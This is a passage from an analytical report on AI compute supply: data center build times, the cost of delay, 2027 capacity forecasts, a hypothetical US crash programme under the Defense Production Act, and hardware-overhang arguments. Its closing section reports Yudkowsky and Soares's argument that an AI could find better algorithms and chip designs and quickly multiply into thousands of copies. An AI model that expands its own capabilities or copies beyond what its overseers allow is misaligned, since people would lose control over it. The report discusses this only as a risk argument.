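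Gigawatt sites have taken longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, though some of those dates were still forecasts. This range isn't directly comparable with xAI's 122 days, because Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing or construction shown in satellite images or permits until the whole campus reaches a gigawatt, while xAI started with a building and stopped at about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI also has to infer power from the cooling equipment visible on roofs, and the true cooling capacity could be half or twice its estimate. Where it had other evidence to compare, its estimates were off by a factor of 1.5 or less.

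xAI has already tried to repeat Colossus at ten times the size. By August 2026 its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had about 1.1 million H100e and 946 megawatts of power for its servers, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). xAI had projected 12 months to reach a gigawatt of total power, and the August figure comes about 18 months after construction began. Ten times the computing capacity thus took at most a year and a half, several times longer than the original but still near the fast end of Epoch AI's range. Better chips helped. At about 2.5 H100e each, Colossus 2 needed fewer than half a million.

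The power again came from gas turbines, some just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports a resulting federal lawsuit under the Clean Air Act, in which the Justice Department has intervened to keep the plant running.

Another tenfold increase would be much harder. SpaceX, which now owns both sites, had 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, and Elon Musk wants it to have closer to ten gigawatts than five by the end of 2027, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, think the plan is real. They estimate a cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, so the six to eight gigawatts that Musk calls a conservative target for 2027 would cost $300 billion to $400 billion.

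Turbine supply is a reason for doubt. In 2025 Solaris expected to have a little over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by mid-2027, and xAI already accounted for two thirds of its order book. Six gigawatts would take more than five times as much equipment, and a new order for large turbines takes two to three years or more to fill. SpaceX may have secured other supplies early, but a rival copying the method would find much of the rental fleet already in use at Memphis.

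The industry-wide trend also suggests a slower pace. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in 2024, and the record for power every ten months. At those rates, a site with ten times the compute of the current leader would take about two years to appear, and one with ten times the power would take almost three years.

### What a year of delay costs

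Companies pay for turbines and deposits because idle time is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the cost with a financial model of a new 100-megawatt site that a hyperscaler funds with its own cash and fills with Nvidia GB200 chips. The model assumes the chips last four years, rent for $10 an hour at first and are busy 70 percent of the time. Revenue reaches nearly $200 million a month at full capacity and declines as newer chips come out. The model covers twelve years, adds a final value of eight times average yearly earnings, and discounts future money at about 6 percent a year after inflation. It averages the results for a site that waits for the grid and one that starts on gas.

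A US site is worth roughly $10 billion in this model. The table shows how much various changes would take off that value.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 3 months | $178 million |
| Delay of 6 months | $353 million |
| Delay of 1 year | $543 million |
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Doubling of the electricity price | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |
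| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

The losses don't rise smoothly because the model discounts by whole years. A delay that pushes chip purchases into the next year lowers their discounted cost.

Electricity matters relatively little because it comes to less than 5 percent of revenue under these assumptions. The cost of delay comes mostly from receiving money later. At a discount rate of 6 percent, receiving $10 billion a year later costs about $570 million, close to the model's $543 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that early capacity leads to better models and more customers. A developer in a race might care most about that advantage, but the estimate barely counts it because a discount rate can't measure it. The true cost to a frontier developer could therefore be much higher.

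For an ordinary landlord it could be lower. If the $10 rental price is per processor, it works out to about $4 per H100e-hour. That is close to what Google agreed to pay SpaceX for chips it could have soon, but about three times what Epoch AI assumes Meta paid on its long leases. The result is very sensitive to revenue. A 5 percent increase in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent, which is more than the site loses if it is delayed by a year.

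An earlier report by the consultancy CRA, *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), estimated that a hyperscaler would pay almost 25 percent more for energy to open a year sooner, whereas Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it should pay at least double. The difference is probably due to hardware, because delaying a data center costs less when the site is cheaper. CRA assumed a capital cost of $12 million per megawatt, while Epoch AI's typical figure for an AI data center is $44 million per megawatt of server power, of which $30 million is for computing equipment.

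### How much will open in 2027

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 2026) forecast that the world would add 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, about as much as it had built in total up to 2024. Brad Gerstner, of the investment firm Altimeter, had called SemiAnalysis's figure of 43 gigawatts too high, and his hunch was about 25.

SemiAnalysis responded with satellite images of 40 data center campuses in advanced construction, which are due to provide more than 24 gigawatts in 2027. Most were over half finished and already had cooling and electrical equipment outside. The capacity of those 40 sites alone would almost reach Gerstner's total, and the firm says it tracks several hundred others at an advanced stage.

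Other reports sound far gloomier. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* passed on a Bloomberg report that a third to a half of US data centers planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled. Goldman Sachs estimated that only half of planned capacity might materialise in the near term, according to The Week. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) expected a little over 100 gigawatts worldwide in five years, or about 20 a year. The estimates count different things:

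| Source | Area and period | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | World, 2027 | Sites expected to finish, tracked by satellite and through leases | 50 GW added |
| Gerstner | World, 2027 | A personal guess | About 25 GW added |
| Sightline Climate, in Knuhtsen and colleagues | United States, 2026 | Capacity expected that year, probably from large public announcements | 12 GW expected, 5 GW under construction |
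| Currence, in Patrizio | 2026 | Announced projects above 50 megawatts | 16 GW scheduled, 5 GW under construction |

Announcing a data center is easy. By April 2026, large users had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of demand to the main Texas grid, where total demand has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues leave most such projects out of their near-term forecasts or date them to 2028 and later, so half of the announced capacity could be delayed without changing those forecasts much. Over six months of alarming headlines, they changed their end-2026 forecast for hyperscalers' own North American sites by about 1 percent and the one for rented sites by less than 5 percent.

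The main disagreement is about how much construction is under way. Sightline found 5 gigawatts in the whole country. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that the two largest hyperscalers alone are building more than that. Their count is more convincing because it relies on photographs of half-built sites, which are better evidence than press releases. But SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and keeps part of its method private, which makes them hard to check.

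Serious projects are also often delayed. Currence found that more than a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 was late. SemiAnalysis says its figure of 43 gigawatts already allows for delays, but even if another quarter were delayed, about 32 gigawatts would remain, well above Gerstner's guess.

### Whether chips or power is the tighter limit

The answer for 2027 depends partly on which construction forecast is right. Colossus 2 runs almost 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt of server power, and Epoch AI's trends for compute and power at the largest sites imply that this figure grows by about 43 percent a year. The table shows how many chips each forecast could support.

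| Capacity added in 2027 | At Colossus 2's efficiency | With 43% more compute per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 29 million H100e | 42 million H100e |
| 43 GW | 51 million | 72 million |
| 50 GW | 59 million | 84 million |

These are upper limits, because some of the new capacity will serve ordinary computing and some of the power may go to cooling instead of servers. Epoch AI estimates that total site power is about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment.

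If chip output stayed at the rate projected for the third quarter of 2026, chipmakers would sell about 36 million H100e in 2027. Even 25 gigawatts of new data center capacity could support them all if they were the more efficient kind. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would sell a little over 80 million. 25 gigawatts would be enough for only about half of those, while 50 gigawatts might be enough for nearly all of them.

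People who buy and make chips mostly describe a chip shortage. In January 2026, Wei said cloud companies had told him they began arranging power five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors may become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028 as more data centers open. But the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant warns that AI companies could end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms."

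Worldwide, chips and memory look like a tighter limit than power in late 2026. Large buyers are still taking wafers away from phone makers, which suggests they expect to have somewhere to run the chips. They could be wrong, since they order chips long before their sites open. A newcomer will not have started arranging power five years ago, so if it outbids others for chips, it may have to wait longer for a site with power than for the chips.

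## What a government crash programme could add

A government that wanted compute sooner than the market would supply it could launch a crash programme, using public money and legal powers to expand capacity as fast as possible. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a US national project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 500 times the compute of Grok 3, the largest model known at the time, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, had previously expected runs of this size around 2030, so the project would save about two years.

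### The 2025 estimate, step by step

Berg and Ho assume that the US government starts the project, that private companies' AI hardware goes into it, and that spending reaches the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget at the height of Apollo was 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the higher figure for three years and assume that political support is not a problem.

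| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion |
| Share spent on hardware | 0.8 |
| Three years of purchases, with speed per dollar improving 30% a year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 |
| Speed per dollar of an H100 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds |
| Utilisation | 0.4 |
| Gain from 8-bit arithmetic | 2 |

Multiplying these together gives the size of the run:

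0.8 × 3.99 × (244 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The utilisation figure is somewhat high. Denain and Wu's range of 15 to 35 percent would cut the result to between 4 × 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho also estimate the hardware from chip sales. They value the AI hardware already in the United States in mid-2025 at $99 billion after depreciation, and project from Nvidia's revenue that US buyers will add about $230 billion a year. Together these come to 27 million H100e, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The utilisation and 8-bit gain in the table give 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead, which is close to their headline figure.

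Berg and Ho expected US buyers to spend the $230 billion a year anyway, and it is almost as much as the Apollo-scale budget. So even in the original estimate, public money does little to increase the number of chips in the country. Most of the gain comes from giving one project the chips that competing companies would otherwise have split.

### How much power 27 million H100e would need

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They start from an eight-chip H100 server, which draws 10,200 watts, and assume that new hardware becomes 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. They add 10 percent for cooling and other site needs, then multiply by the 40 percent utilisation.

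That last step looks like a mistake, because a chip that is moving data or waiting for it still draws power. Omitting the step gives 18.5 gigawatts. Later figures from Epoch AI also suggest that the total is well above 7.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a power draw of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e, before counting servers or cooling. With those included, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e, would need 30 gigawatts.

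| Basis for the estimate | Power for 27 million H100e |
|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 7.4 GW |
| Berg and Ho, without the utilisation step | 18.5 GW |
| Chips sold by late 2025, chips alone | 18 GW |
| Colossus 2, server power | 23 GW |
| Chips sold by the end of 2025, whole data center | 40 GW |

The last figure is too high for a project in 2027, because newer chips do more computation per watt. But the 18.5-gigawatt figure depends on large efficiency gains, so it is closer to a minimum than to a middle estimate.

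Berg and Ho thought power would not hold back the project even if all the chips were at one site. They pointed to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which would be enough if the project needed 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of what it would need at 18.5. Alternatively, they suggested enlarging a site already under construction, at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and supplying it from nearby power plants. They calculated that this would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, the shares rise to about 10 and 29 percent.

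The government could afford the gas plants, since 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion at Berg and Ho's prices. But turbines are in short supply, so it would have to take them from other buyers, some of whom need them for data centres that the government would want to use.

The conclusion about power therefore fails for a single site. It is much more plausible if the chips stay where they are, since companies are already arranging power for them. The government could then use the scattered sites for experiments and AI agents, but would have trouble combining them for one enormous training run.

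### Private spending has passed Apollo's share

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that the largest US technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, or about 2 percent of US GDP and 2.7 times the Apollo-scale budget. The forecast has since gone up. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the October spending guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and got $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. He thinks spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

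The comparison is imperfect because the companies also spend abroad and buy things other than AI hardware. Google said that 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking. If the same share held for all four companies, they would spend about $475 billion on servers and networking in 2026, compared with $195 billion a year for hardware in Berg and Ho's project.

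American companies have also accumulated the hardware sooner than Berg and Ho expected. About three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If the United States had the same share of the world's stock in September 2026, it had about 31 million H100e, of which perhaps 25 million were running. Berg and Ho did not expect 27 million until the end of 2027.

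By then, on the same assumptions, the United States would have about 58 million H100e running if world chip output stays at its late 2026 rate, or 80 million if it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. That is enough for 4 to 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, using Berg and Ho's formula. A national project could now be larger than they estimated, but almost all of its hardware would exist even without the project.

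Fitzgerald found that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. If private money ran short, a government could keep the expansion going, but to double the current rate of spending it would have to spend about three times Apollo's peak share of GDP.

### What pooling would add

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling US compute, even with no new power plants, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move it about a year ahead. The figures for the end of 2025 broadly support this. The five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks had 6.1 million H100e between them, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute has recently grown fourfold a year, and at that rate it would take about 11 months to reach the combined total. A pool of every AI chip running in the United States,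 perhaps 12 million H100e, would have seven times OpenAI's compute, an amount OpenAI would take about 17 months to reach.

Using the larger pool would require companies to shut down cloud services, advertising systems and chatbots. Renting the smaller pool, the five developers' compute, would cost between $73 billion and $240 billion a year if the government paid market rates, which recent deals imply are about $1 billion to $3.3 billion a month for each million H100e. At the upper end, rent would use up the whole Apollo-scale budget, leaving no money for new chips.

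Compensation could be lower if developers joined willingly and kept some of their customers. They would also have to share methods they now keep from each other. Without a common research programme, pooling would leave the government managing five separate projects.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The main US law for directing industry is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Berg and Ho rely on it for much of their project. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in force. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. It covers both goods and services, so a government could try to use it for computing time as well as chips and turbines. Title III provides loans, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production.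 Title VII allows voluntary agreements with industry and lets the government demand information from companies. In 2023, President Biden used the Act to order developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

A priority order under Title I can move the government to the front of the queue, but it doesn't increase the factory's output. If Nvidia filled only government orders, the project could get more than half of the world's new AI compute, judging by Nvidia's share of past sales. Most of those chips would have gone to American companies anyway.

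Berg and Ho also say the government could use the Act to requisition energy supplies. But Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953. The Act would therefore not let a government simply seize a data center or a power plant. To control chip distribution across the civilian market, the President would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship. The current shortage might make those findings fairly easy to justify.

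Title III is the part that could increase production, but its budget has been small compared with private spending on AI. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all uses of the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, less than 2 percent of what the four largest spenders plan for 2026 alone. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall need an act of Congress, but presidents can waive this rule in an emergency or to prevent a severe shortage, and often have. The money can go only to businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom, so it could not help pay for a factory in Taiwan.

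The Act can also lapse, as it did in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Most of the powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but the administration was still using the Act in October, in one case to boost oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days, and would restrict priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. A three-year national AI project could run into both limits.

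Recent uses of the Defense Production Act give an idea of its usual scale. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a grant of up to $50 million for a two-year project to add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia, less than a third of the power Colossus 2's servers use. The administration has also declared transformers and power lines essential to national defence, which makes them eligible for funding and could help data centers indirectly.

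In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others had discussed using the Act to press the board of Nvidia, the largest chip company, to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the law doesn't let a president make such an appointment, but an unnamed official said it could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened", according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (2026).

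### Faster permits and guaranteed orders

A government could save some projects many months by removing obstacles to building gas plants and pipelines, because sites that run on their own gas plants open about a year sooner than those that wait for the grid. The Defense Production Act does not give the government a general power to override environmental permits, so a crash programme might need new legislation to do that.

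The benefit of faster permits depends on how many finished chips are waiting for a site. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Microsoft had spent less than analysts expected, partly because other companies delivered data center capacity late. But Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by only $5 billion, or about 3 percent. If chip supply remains the tighter limit, faster permits would mostly change where companies install chips.

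Guaranteed orders could increase the supply of chips. A chipmaker risks losing billions if it builds a factory and demand then falls. If a government promised to buy the output for several years, it would take on that risk, and the chipmaker could build more. But a new factory takes two to three years, so a promise made at the end of 2026 would add few chips before 2029.

### What mobilisation did in the 1940s

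The Manhattan Project shows how much a government can do for a single urgent programme. The US Army took charge in 1942 and tested the first bomb just under three years later, in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, more than 80 percent of which went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium. It could use the top wartime priority rating, AAA, to get materials ahead of other users. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent it more than 14,000 tons of silver to make electromagnets.

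These methods worked partly because the project was small compared with the rest of the war economy, so the government could take the copper, steel and labour it needed from many other users. AI companies are already the largest buyers of the most advanced chips, so a government that gave an AI project priority would mostly take chips from other AI projects.

Aircraft production is a better guide to expanding a whole industry. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output grew 14-fold from 1940 to 1943, or about 2.4-fold a year. AI compute sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, in peacetime. Part of that growth comes from better chips, so the number of chips has grown more slowly, but the comparison gives little reason to expect mobilisation to make growth much faster.

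Conversion also took time. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in spring 1941. The plant finished its first complete bomber about a year and a half later and did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944. The government stopped civilian car production in early 1942, which freed workers, materials and factory space for weapons.

The chip industry has already made much of the equivalent conversion, from other chips to AI chips. Under Chiam and colleagues' forecast for 2027, a government could give AI only 16 percent more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers by stopping all other use of them. To add more than that, it would need new factories, which now take about as long to build as Willow Run took to reach full production.

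### Prices, time and Taiwan

Berg and Ho acknowledge that their estimate leaves out a national project's effect on prices, which could be large. Suppose a government spent $244 billion on top of the $730 billion that the four companies plan for 2026, and the supply of chips and data centers stayed fixed. The government would get a quarter of the supply, prices would rise by a third, and the companies would get a quarter less than before. The project would gain compute, but the country would gain only what its buyers took from foreign buyers. A government could avoid bidding up prices by using priority orders, but then its suppliers' other customers would wait longer.

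Large training runs also take time that money cannot easily save. Developers usually test a method at intermediate sizes before a much larger run, and Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If developers scaled up by a factor of ten at a time, they would first do runs of 5 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The larger of these would take about four weeks with 27 million H100e, so most of the delay would come from people finding out what went wrong, fixing it and deciding what to do next. AI agents might shorten that work. A project could also use the compute for experiments instead of a single giant run.

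A war over Taiwan could give the United States its strongest reason to start a crash programme while cutting off most of the chips for it. US law cannot keep TSMC's Taiwanese factories running during an attack or a blockade, and the company's 3-nanometre factory in Arizona will not be ready before the second half of 2027. Berg and Ho reply that war would also make governments try harder, but extra effort could not quickly replace a lost factory. The existing stock of chips would then be worth far more than nine months of output, and pooling it would be almost the only way for the project to get more compute.

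### Whether a government would do it

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The Department of Energy then began publicly comparing AI to the Manhattan Project. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, which brings together government data, national laboratory supercomputers and private partners to speed up scientific research. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but it does not merge the frontier developers or take over their chips, and those developers were still competing with one another in late 2026.

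There are good reasons to doubt that the US government will go much further. Electricity, steel and jet engines became essential to military power, but the government mostly bought them from private companies. It kept the sensitive parts of weapons secret without taking over the industries that supplied them. It could treat AI the same way, by buying access to models and building its own secret applications.

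The comparison with nuclear weapons would fit better if one AI system could give its owner a decisive military advantage with little further work. Making and assembling enough chips would then be the difficult step that a government could control, as enriching uranium was for the bomb. Berg and Ho do not predict a national project, but they think it unwise to rule one out. The case for one has weakened in one respect since they wrote, because private companies now spend far more than the project they considered would have. A government that already has access to those companies' best models would gain little by outspending them, and would probably need a strong military reason to force them to pool their compute.

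## Hardware overhang and the argument for moving early

A crash programme assumes that the software is ready and more chips would help, but chips could also accumulate for years before someone writes the software for a far more capable AI system. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers finish the software for one. Owners could then divert their hardware to the new system and soon run many copies of it. If hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, the first powerful system will cost a lot to run and will stay rare for a while.

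### Three meanings, one example

People use the term in several other ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), a forum post, reports an informal poll of friends, who gave different definitions. The most common definition was a situation in which enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This definition isn't very useful, because the amount of hardware needed depends on the software, and good enough methods would need very little.

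Three meanings are clearer. Llama 3 70B, a language model Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia chips, can illustrate all of them.

**Running many copies.** AI Impacts uses "hardware overhang" in this sense. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous devrandom (2024) calculated how many copies of the model could run on the cluster that trained it. One H100 produces about 2,000 tokens a second with this model, so if each copy needs 40, one chip can run 50 copies and the cluster can run 1.2 million.

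A commenter objected that the chips would run out of memory first, because each copy has to store its own working context. The commenter estimated that a million copies of a much larger model, with 100 trillion parameters (learned numbers), would need around 10 million chips if each copy's context took up 1 percent as much memory as the model itself. At that ratio, 24,000 chips would run only about 2,400 copies. Another commenter replied that, judging by what developers charge, producing text is only three to ten times less efficient than reading it. But those prices date from 2024, when many requests were short, and AI agents working on long tasks need much more context.

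**Scaling up training.** AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) uses "overhang" to mean how much leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities, mainly through larger training runs. Suppose a rule had limited every developer to training on a 24,000-chip cluster until the end of 2025 and then lapsed. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by then, so it could have put roughly 70 times as much compute into a run of the same length, if the work could be split efficiently across that many chips.

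An entry in the LessWrong forum's encyclopedia describes an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently. If a new method cut the work per token by a factor of ten, the same 24,000 chips could run 12 million copies of the model, memory permitting. The entry's example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. Over those fifteen years, the gain from algorithms was only about one doubling a year, and gains like that cause a sudden jump only if they arrive together.

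A developer can have one kind of overhang without the others. For example, if it puts all its chips into a single training run, it has no room for a larger one, but when the run ends it can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies of the trained model.

### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

The best-known argument about overhangs starts from a forecast that several AI researchers had made. They expected computers as powerful as the human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and human-level AI to follow within about twenty years. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked what would happen if the software took longer. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

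1. More hardware makes an AI system more effective, because it can run faster, become larger or run in more copies.
2. Human-level AI needs both enough hardware and the right software, and one of the two will arrive last.
3. If hardware arrives last, the first human-level system will use nearly all the compute its makers can afford. They will have little left for more copies, so further progress can go only as fast as hardware improves.
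4. If software arrives last, hardware will already have passed the level that one system needs. The makers can run many copies, or much faster ones, as soon as the software works.
5. Human-level AI that comes early will therefore bring gradual change, and human-level AI that comes late will bring sudden change.

Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth. He also gave reasons why software might be the last obstacle. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved comparably. Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten.

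The growth rate of computing capacity determines how much a delay in software matters. If hardware reaches the level needed for one copy and then doubles every D months, a delay of t months leaves room for

copies at the start = 2^(t/D)

| Delay before the software arrives | Copies if hardware doubles every 9 months | Copies if it doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 16 | 2.8 |
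| 5 years | about 100 | 5.7 |

The world's stock of computing capacity currently doubles roughly every nine months. At that pace, if the idea needed to build an AI system arrives five years from now, there will be enough hardware to run about 100 copies for every one that could run today. If growth slows to a doubling every two years, there will be enough for fewer than six.

The argument assumes that developers leave the extra hardware unused while they wait for better software. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, found this surprising because hardware can partly make up for poor software, so a project that could buy it cheaply should already have bought a lot. Another participant answered that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that it works badly until it suddenly works well. That would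 answer the objection, but the sudden change would then come mainly from the algorithm, and someone would still have to explain why algorithms would improve so abruptly.

### When money can quickly become chips

An actor doesn't need spare chips if it can buy them fast enough. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, expected owners to keep buying hardware for new copies until an extra copy earned less than its computing cost. In his later book, Bostrom suggested that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by purchasing hardware. In terms of the formula for usable capacity given earlier,

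copies after T years = usable capacity after T years ÷ compute needed per copy

Spare hardware raises this number immediately, and money raises it once the chips arrive and have power.

One participant in a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book imagined an AI system in 2030 that runs on hardware costing $100 million. A large government that raised $100 billion could rent 1,000 times as much hardware or have it built quickly. He added another factor of 1,000 for software improvements and concluded that the system could become a million times more powerful soon after its invention.

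The first factor of 1,000 would take a buyer from about 2,300 H100e, which cost $100 million, to 2.3 million, which cost $100 billion. These figures assume 2026 prices of $50 billion per gigawatt and the efficiency of Colossus 2. At the production rate projected for the third quarter of 2026, the world would make 2.3 million H100e in less than a month, but a single buyer can't get them all, so the expansion would take longer.

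| How the government gets the hardware | Time until it runs | Copies of the $100 million system |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a site the size of Colossus 1 | Weeks, if the owner agrees | About 120 |
| Buys a quarter of world output, for sites that already have power | About 6 months | 1,000 |
| Builds new sites with gas turbines | About 18 months | 1,000 |
| Builds new sites and waits for the grid | About 30 months | 1,000 |

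The six months allow three months for purchases and up to three for installation. Even 1,000 copies is an overestimate if the government buys quickly, because its orders would push up prices. The four largest American buyers plan to spend about $180 billion a quarter. If the government spent another $100 billion in one quarter and supply stayed fixed, prices would rise by about 55 percent and the money would pay for only 650 copies. Spending the same amount over a year would raise prices by 14 percent and pay for about 880.

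The fastest real expansion was also much slower than the example requires. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, developers and cloud companies suddenly wanted far more chips, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Conditions were favorable, since factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs without much trouble (Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, 2026).

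The starting figure of $100 million is even more out of date. A government with $100 billion could pay for only about two years of OpenAI's compute at the company's 2026 budget. A thousandfold increase is still possible if a small team with little hardware finds a much better method and a state or hyperscaler adopts it. The increase would be far smaller for a system that a frontier developer is already running on most of its hardware.

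### The case for using hardware as it appears

If a late breakthrough is dangerous because hardware has piled up, developers could try to prevent the buildup. Sandberg considered two ways to do this. He thought removing the software obstacles sooner would be very hard, and he doubted that anyone would want to slow the improvement of hardware.

OpenAI later argued for moving early. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which favours a gradual transition because people and institutions need time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. He wrote that developing AGI sooner was more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" (quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). Takeoff is the transition from the first AGI to much more capable systems. If developers always build the best systems that current hardware allows,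 each new chip adds a little capability and no overhang builds up. If they wait ten years, a system that would once have filled a large data center might run on a small cluster.

One reader of the passage objected that an early AGI could arrive while developers still had plenty of room to use more compute, which would mean a larger overhang. This is true if AGI comes early because the problem turns out to be easy. OpenAI's argument works better as advice against deliberate delay, because developers who spend ten years researching a hard problem use new hardware as it arrives, whereas a ten-year pause leaves that hardware available to whoever resumes the work.

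Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly because intelligence may have thresholds. The step from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual, but on an evolutionary timescale it was quick, and other animals couldn't adapt in time. An AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might be just capable enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs. Thousands of copies could follow soon afterwards, even if developers had carefully used up the available hardware beforehand. They also note that a modern data center needs as much electricity as a small city, while a person needs about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison shows that large efficiency gains are physically possible, but gives little indication of how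 soon AI could achieve them.

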